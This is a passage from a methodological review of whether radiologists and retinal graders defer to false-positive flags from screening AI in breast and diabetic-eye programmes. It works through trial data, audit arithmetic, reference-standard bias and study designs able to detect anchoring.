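Lång and colleagues conclude that access to the AI's output did not seem to cause a harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate stayed the same. The trial shows that specificity did not fall in this pathway, with this AI and these mostly experienced radiologists. The overall false-positive rate does not show whether individual readers deferred to false flags.

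The researchers designed the trial to exploit bias, expecting low scores to make readers less willing to recall and high scores to make them more willing. They also note that single reading produces fewer false positives than double reading. Needless recalls could therefore have fallen at low scores and risen at high ones, leaving the total unchanged.

Suppose two human readers wrongly recall 30 of every 1,000 healthy women. A programme brings in an AI and gives low-scoring mammograms to only one reader, which by itself would cut the wrong recalls to 16. The AI also flags 50 healthy women whom human readers had not suspected. Independent readers would clear 90% of them and recall five, for a total of 21. Readers who defer to the AI in a fifth of these cases would recall 14, which brings the total back to 30. An audit would show no change, even though deference had added nine wrong recalls.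 A more accurate AI could hide deference in the same way, because it would flag fewer healthy women.

False positives in Denmark's programme fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women with AI-assisted reading, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is a large gain for healthy women, but it doesn't show how readers treated the AI's mistakes. The rate could have fallen even if readers sometimes deferred to them.

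Without randomisation, the comparison can be unreliable. PRAIM's radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and their choices were related to how suspicious the mammogram was. The raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4 without it. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this choice and for who read the examinations, the rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 against 38.3. The adjustment is reasonable and held up in several checks, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on it.

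Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies and found no overall change in recalls (a ratio of 1.00). Recalls fell by 11% where the AI sorted the cases and rose by 12% where it replaced a reader, though that increase is uncertain. Most of the studies were simulations on old records, and several also took the arbitration decisions from those records. The original arbitrators had never seen an AI flag, so those studies can't show whether arbitrators defer to one.

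MASAI could still provide a direct measurement. Its team did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms, but is storing the trial's images for later analysis. Running the same version on them would identify healthy women in the control group who would have scored 10. Two radiologists read such women's mammograms in both groups, but only the readers in the AI group could see the score. If the control readers cleared, say, 96% of these women, the 92% cleared in the AI group would imply a deference rate of about 4%.

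### The detection software of twenty years ago

Software has lowered readers' specificity in live screening before. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues studied 222,135 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 American centres, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection during that period. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the software arrived, NEJM Clinician reports, or 30 more needless recalls per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by 19.7% and the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

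Radiologists can recall more women even when they reject almost all of the software's marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, cites an early study in which they rejected 97.4% of the marks, and the recall rate still rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. This happened because the software makes so many marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case. At that rate, 1,000 women would have 2,800 marks between them, and accepting 2.6% would leave about 73, more than enough to produce 12 extra recalls. All 19 radiologists in the *Comparison* experiment recalled more women when they used the software.

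A later comparison of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, described in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, found no such loss. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it. The software did not improve sensitivity either, and radiologists may have learned to ignore its marks.

Newer AI makes fewer false marks than older software. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* compared the two on the same 242 mammograms without cancer. The older software put false marks on 83% of them and the AI on 52%, with 69% fewer false marks per image. False marks on half of all healthy women's mammograms would still be a lot, so live programmes have restricted what readers see. MASAI withheld marks from about 70% of examinations, partly to avoid false positives, and PRAIM's AI classed only 1.5% as suspicious enough for an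 alert.

### One reader or a panel

The people who judge the marks have also changed. American centres typically rely on one radiologist. With the older software, that radiologist had to look at the mammogram before seeing the marks, then decide which ones mattered. In Stockholm, Aberdeen and Lehnen's unit, women flagged only by the AI were recalled only if a group was convinced they should be, and the group already knew that its colleagues had found nothing. Low recall rates from such groups are little guide to how a reader working alone would respond. MASAI is only a partial exception, because its single readers did not handle the highest scores.

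Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve the PPV of Mammography Recalls for General Radiologists?* (July 2026) reports that with AI, the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%, while the recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. These figures imply that for every 1,000 women screened, about one more cancer was found and about 12 more healthy women were recalled, which is a loss of specificity despite the favourable headline result.

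## What accuracy studies of retinal AI show and leave out

Most studies of retinal AI stop earlier in the pathway than the breast-screening trials did. They run the software on photographs that people have already graded and count how often its results match the human grades. This measures the AI's own specificity, but not how often graders would defer to its false positives.

### Eight systems on the same photographs

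The North East London evaluation covered 202,886 screening encounters from 2021 and 2022. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 manufacturers, and eight accepted. Each system classified the same photographs without access to the human grades. The table shows the share of encounters each system flagged, with the final human grade as the reference.

| System | Flagged, no observable retinopathy | Flagged, no referable retinopathy | Flagged, referable retinopathy |
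|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 4.3% | 13.5% | 84.2% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 19.1% | 87.0% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 25.5% | 89.8% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 24.6% | 83.7% |
| EyeArt 3.0 | 26.4% | 39.8% | 98.2% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| EyeCheckup | 50.6% | 60.1% | 95.8% |
| NEC | 61.4% | 69.5% | 98.7% |

The rates for "no referable retinopathy" are higher because that group also includes people with mild disease (R1M0).

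Operating point explains only part of the variation. DRISTi and Remidio found almost the same share of referable disease, but DRISTi flagged more than four times as many people with no observable retinopathy. EyeArt was both more sensitive and more specific than EyeCheckup. A programme can therefore sometimes reduce the harm from graders' deference to the AI by choosing a different product. MONA, the most specific system, missed about 16% of referable disease, mostly mild retinopathy with maculopathy. It flagged 98.4% of R2 cases and 96.8% of R3 cases.

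Within a single system, the false-positive rate for people with no observable retinopathy differed between population groups by 0.5 to 44 percentage points. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 25.4% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66.4% of those aged 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues think that cataracts and small pupils make older people's photographs harder to read. EyeArt flagged a higher percentage of Black people than White people (48.1% against 35.8%), while DRISTi flagged a lower percentage (37.8% against 54.4%).

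Deference could turn these differences into unequal rates of unnecessary referral. This example again assumes that independent graders would clear 90% of the AI's false positives and that graders defer to the AI in 20% of cases. Deference to EyeArt would then lower specificity by 5.9 percentage points among people aged 45 to 59 and by 10.1 points among those aged 75 or over. These are upper estimates, because a grader can accept a flag and still record R1M0.

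Some of these flags meant that the software could not assess the photographs, not that it had found disease. Rudnicka and colleagues counted these as positive because a person would have to look at the photographs. A grader who defers to such a result would probably record the photographs as ungradable and refer the patient for a slit-lamp examination.

Some of the false positives were probably real disease, because a second person never checks most of the image sets that a primary grader records as R0. Rudnicka and colleagues cite work in which human graders missed 11% of R1 cases. At that rate, about 4,900 of the 131,669 London encounters recorded as free of retinopathy would have been R1M0. If MONA flagged them as often as it flagged other R1M0 cases, they would make up more than a third of its false positives. The same calculation for NEC gives about 6%. The missed cases are probably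 fainter than average, so both shares may be too high, but errors in the human grades distort the results of a system with few false positives more than those of a system with many.

### An earlier version of EyeArt

An older study shows how much specificity depends on what counts as a false positive. In *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021) ran EyeArt 2.1 on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from three English programmes. Specificity was 68% for people with no retinopathy and 54.0% for everyone without referable disease. Nearly half of the false positives in the second group were people with mild retinopathy, which the software had correctly detected.

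The equivalent figures for version 3.0 in the London evaluation were 73.6% and 60.2%. The newer version may be better, but the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different years and only some of the same places.

In the study with "prospective" in its title, EyeArt ran in parallel with usual care. No grader used its output, and it did not affect what happened to patients. Both studies therefore measured the AI alone. The pathway's specificity could be much higher, but an accuracy study on stored photographs cannot show how much higher, because that depends on how many false positives graders clear. The pathway's specificity would be 97.7% if graders cleared 95% of EyeArt 2.1's false positives, and 77% if they cleared half.

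### Specialists who checked the AI's referrals

A screening programme run by Stanford University provides some evidence about clearance. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Dow, Khan and colleagues, describes seven clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area that used IDx-DR for 12 months. The system looked for more than mild retinopathy, and the programme referred everyone it flagged to an ophthalmologist. Retina specialists also read some of the photographs. The researchers used in-person eye examinations as the reference for the people who later had one.

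They then calculated what would have happened if an experienced specialist had over-read the AI's positive results before any referral.

| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' consensus, from photographs | 69.5% | 96.9% |
| AI alone | 95.5% | 60.3% |
| AI, then one specialist for its positives | 95.5% | 98.2% |

Based on the percentages, the AI wrongly flagged about 23 of 58 people without the disease, and the specialist cleared all but one of them. That is about 95% of the false positives, though from very few cases.

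The meaning of the 95% figure depends on whether the specialist knew the AI's result, which Dow and colleagues do not say. If the specialist knew, the figure already includes the effect of any deference to the AI and is encouraging. If not, it shows how well a specialist judges without the AI's result and provides no evidence about anchoring.

The over-reading specialist rejected none of the AI's correct flags, while the consensus of specialists found only 69.5% of the disease from photographs. This difference in sensitivity is slight evidence of anchoring, since a reader who knew that the AI had flagged an image might give the flag some weight. But the two figures come from partly different patients, and chance could account for much of the gap.

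The AI's 60.3% specificity is also misleadingly low. Most of the people examined in person were there because the AI had flagged them or could not read their photographs, so healthy people with negative results were under-represented. Across the programme, the AI flagged 19% of the 776 encounters it could read. If the people examined were typical of others with the same AI result, its specificity would have been about 89% and its sensitivity about 80%. The clearance rate is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers only people the AI flagged.

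Dow and colleagues summarise other studies of IDx-DR, which found specificities of 90.7% in the trial that led to its American authorisation, 93.8% and 86% in the Netherlands, 81.8% in Spain and 66.7% in Germany. Differences in patients, cameras, reference standards and the use of pupil-dilating drops affect these figures. A programme estimating the harm from graders deferring to the AI can't safely use a specificity from another country's study.

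### Readers who never saw the AI

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. They make clear that three retina specialists had labelled every image independently, without seeing the AI's output. The researchers then reconstructed a pathway in which the AI and one specialist each classified an image, and another specialist's existing label settled any disagreement.

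For diabetic retinopathy, the AI wrongly flagged 72 images. The reconstructed pathway cleared 65 to 70 of them (90% to 97%), depending on which two specialists it used. It cleared an image only if both specialists had called it negative, so each specialist must have called at least that many of the 72 negative.

This supports the earlier assumption of a 90% independent clearance rate, at least for specialists. The result may still overstate their performance, because their own labels helped determine the reference standard and the researchers excluded images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify. False flags would be hardest to clear on those images.

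The same readers did less well with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The pathway cleared between 64% and 94% of the AI's false positives, depending on the pair of specialists. One specialist had called 17.4% of images positive for this disease and another 7.8%. Auditors who compared clearance rates without accounting for such differences could mistake a reader's tendency to call images positive for deference to the AI.

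Even complete deference to the AI would have reduced this pathway's specificity for diabetic retinopathy by only about one percentage point. The AI's own specificity was 98.9% because it looked for moderate or worse disease. Baek and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI's manufacturer, say that automation bias would need testing if arbitrators could see the earlier decisions.

### A before-and-after study instead of a masked comparison

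None of these retinal studies compares graders who can see the AI's result with graders who cannot, on the same programme's false positives. Sayres and colleagues compared ophthalmologists working with and without AI assistance, but outside a working programme. The Navarre programme comes closest in ordinary care, because the same general practitioners graded without the AI until July 2020 and saw its proposals after that.

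Pinto and colleagues report referrals, but not specificity, for 2018–2019 and 2022–2023. Between those periods, the doctors' average referral rate fell by 13.3%, while the share of screened patients whom ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. A larger proportion of referrals therefore led to an examination, whereas widespread deference to false flags would be expected to lower that proportion.

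Better photographs may explain part of this improvement. Doctors have to refer unreadable studies, and the AI classed 12.2% of studies as unreadable in 2019 and 7% in 2023. Also, an ophthalmologist's decision to call someone in isn't a diagnosis.

The programme already has much of the data it would need to estimate how much its doctors defer to the AI. Pinto and colleagues ran the AI on most of the photographs from before 2020, when doctors could not see its results, so they can identify the people it would have flagged. If masked experts regraded flagged photographs from both periods to find the false positives, the researchers could compare how often doctors cleared them with and without seeing the AI's proposal. Changes in the doctors' experience and in the photographs would still complicate the comparison.

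### When the reference graders have seen the AI

To tell whether an AI's flag is false, researchers need a reference standard, which in retinal studies is often another human grade. If the people who provide that grade can see the AI's result, anchoring can lead them to agree with some of its mistakes, which researchers then count as correct.

Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 healthy people, so its true specificity is 90%. If reference graders who can see the flags wrongly agree with 20 of them, the study counts those 20 people as having the disease. That leaves 980 people in the healthy group, 900 of whom the AI cleared, so its measured specificity is 91.8%. Its measured sensitivity probably rises too, because the study counts the 20 misclassified people as cases the AI correctly detected.

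The distortion grows with the AI's false-positive rate. If k is the share of false flags that the reference graders wrongly accept, then:

measured specificity = S_AI ÷ [S_AI + (1 − S_AI) × (1 − k)]

If k is 20%, a system with a true specificity of 60% would appear to have a specificity of 65.2%, and one with a true specificity of 38.6% would appear to have 44.0%.

The error is more serious when a programme uses its own final grade to judge the whole pathway. In the example, the final graders refer 20 healthy people because they went along with the AI. If their grade is also the reference standard, all 20 count as correct referrals, and the pathway's measured specificity is 100% when its true specificity is 98%. The programme cannot detect deference to the AI with this kind of audit, however common it is.

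The London evaluation and Heydon's study avoid this problem because the human grades did not depend on the AI. At Stanford, the AI's result was often the reason for the reference examination, and an examiner who knew this could have leaned towards the AI's result. The examiners still disagreed with about half of the AI's positive results, so any deference was far from complete.

Anchoring can affect the reference standard more when images are difficult to grade. Dow and colleagues measured agreement among up to six human assessments of each person, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The score was 0.71 when the AI and the examination agreed, but 0.06 when they differed. In those disputed cases, an outside suggestion could easily change the reference grade.

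*Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (Uy, Fielding and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 15 prospective studies that compared AI with trained human graders. Five of the studies did not state whether the graders were masked to the AI's results. This omission makes the risk of bias unclear, but it is not evidence that the graders saw the results or deferred to them.

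Pooled specificity in the patient-level studies was 92.0%, higher than any of the London systems achieved for non-referable disease. Reference grades influenced by the AI's result are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if graders in every study had wrongly accepted 20% of the AI's false flags, true specificity would still be about 90.2%. Uy and colleagues also left ungradable images out of their analysis. In addition, the studies tested AI for referable disease, while the London evaluation counted a flag for any retinopathy as positive.

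### The same decisions scored against two standards

A reference standard can distort a study of how people defer to an AI, even when those who set the standard never see the AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. They scored the answers against the labels in a public image collection, and then against the judgement of a separate radiology panel that had not seen the AI's predictions.

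The AI raised students' accuracy against the public labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call positive or negative. On the other 27, accuracy by the panel's standard rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the main analysis found no significant effect. Most of the apparent benefit came from the uncertain images, where the AI moved students towards the public labels.

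The direction of over-reliance also depended on how the researchers scored the uncertain images, although the students' answers were the same in both analyses. When the researchers counted these images as healthy, students accepted a wrong AI answer in 354 cases, 247 of which were false alarms. When they counted the images as diseased, students accepted a wrong AI answer in 533 cases, all of which were missed disease.

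The panel's standard wasn't clearly better, because its members often disagreed about the exact grade. The participants were students with no medical training, but retinal grading has similar borderline cases, such as a patch of exudates that covers almost half the optic disc. If a grader accepts the AI's flag on that eye, a researcher who labels it M0 will count the decision as harmful deference, while one who labels it M1 will count it as a correct referral. A study of deference should report borderline eyes separately or check whether its result holds when their labels change.

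### Study designs that can detect anchoring

Macdonald and colleagues recommend building up evidence in stages, from studies of archived photographs to studies in which the AI affects real care. Only studies at the final stage directly test how the AI changes graders' behaviour in a working programme.

| Design | What happens | Evidence about graders' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Archived accuracy study | The AI classifies photographs that people have already graded | None |
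| Silent trial | The AI runs alongside the live service, but nobody acts on its results | None |
| Before-and-after study | The programme starts using the AI on a set date | Some, mixed with other changes over time |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Centres start using the AI at different times | Stronger, with adjustment for changes over time |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which people or centres have the AI pathway | Strongest for the effect of the whole pathway |

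A silent trial tests the AI on current patients and equipment. It can reveal technical failures that do not occur on a research server, and can check whether the AI's accuracy holds up locally before a programme relies on it. But graders work through the same queue as before and do not see the AI's results, so the trial cannot show whether they would anchor on the AI. Running it for longer would only measure the AI's specificity more precisely.

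Even a randomised trial of the whole pathway would not isolate anchoring. Suppose specificity falls by two percentage points when an AI replaces the primary grader. The remaining graders may have deferred to the AI, but they may also have made their usual mistakes on a larger number of false positives from the AI. The change in which images reached them could also have affected their decisions. The programme would learn from the trial how many more healthy people it was referring, but not whether hiding the AI's result would help.

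Hiding the AI's result from graders in a random half of the flagged cases would answer that question, but it would not measure any influence the queue itself has on masked graders.

Such a test could be fairly small. Suppose masked graders clear 90% of false flags, and graders who see the AI's result defer to it in 10% of cases, which lowers their clearance to 81%. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 240 false flags for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. EyeArt 3.0 flagged 26.4% of people without retinopathy in London, and at that rate about 1,800 such people would provide enough false flags for both groups. The required number would be larger in practice, because the calculation treats every decision as independent, but each grader makes many decisions and graders differ in how readily they defer.

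The North East London programme has 40 graders, so a test there could include more people than the handful in most reader studies. Setting the reference standard would be harder, because separate graders who had not seen the AI's result or the first decision would have to regrade every flagged photograph.
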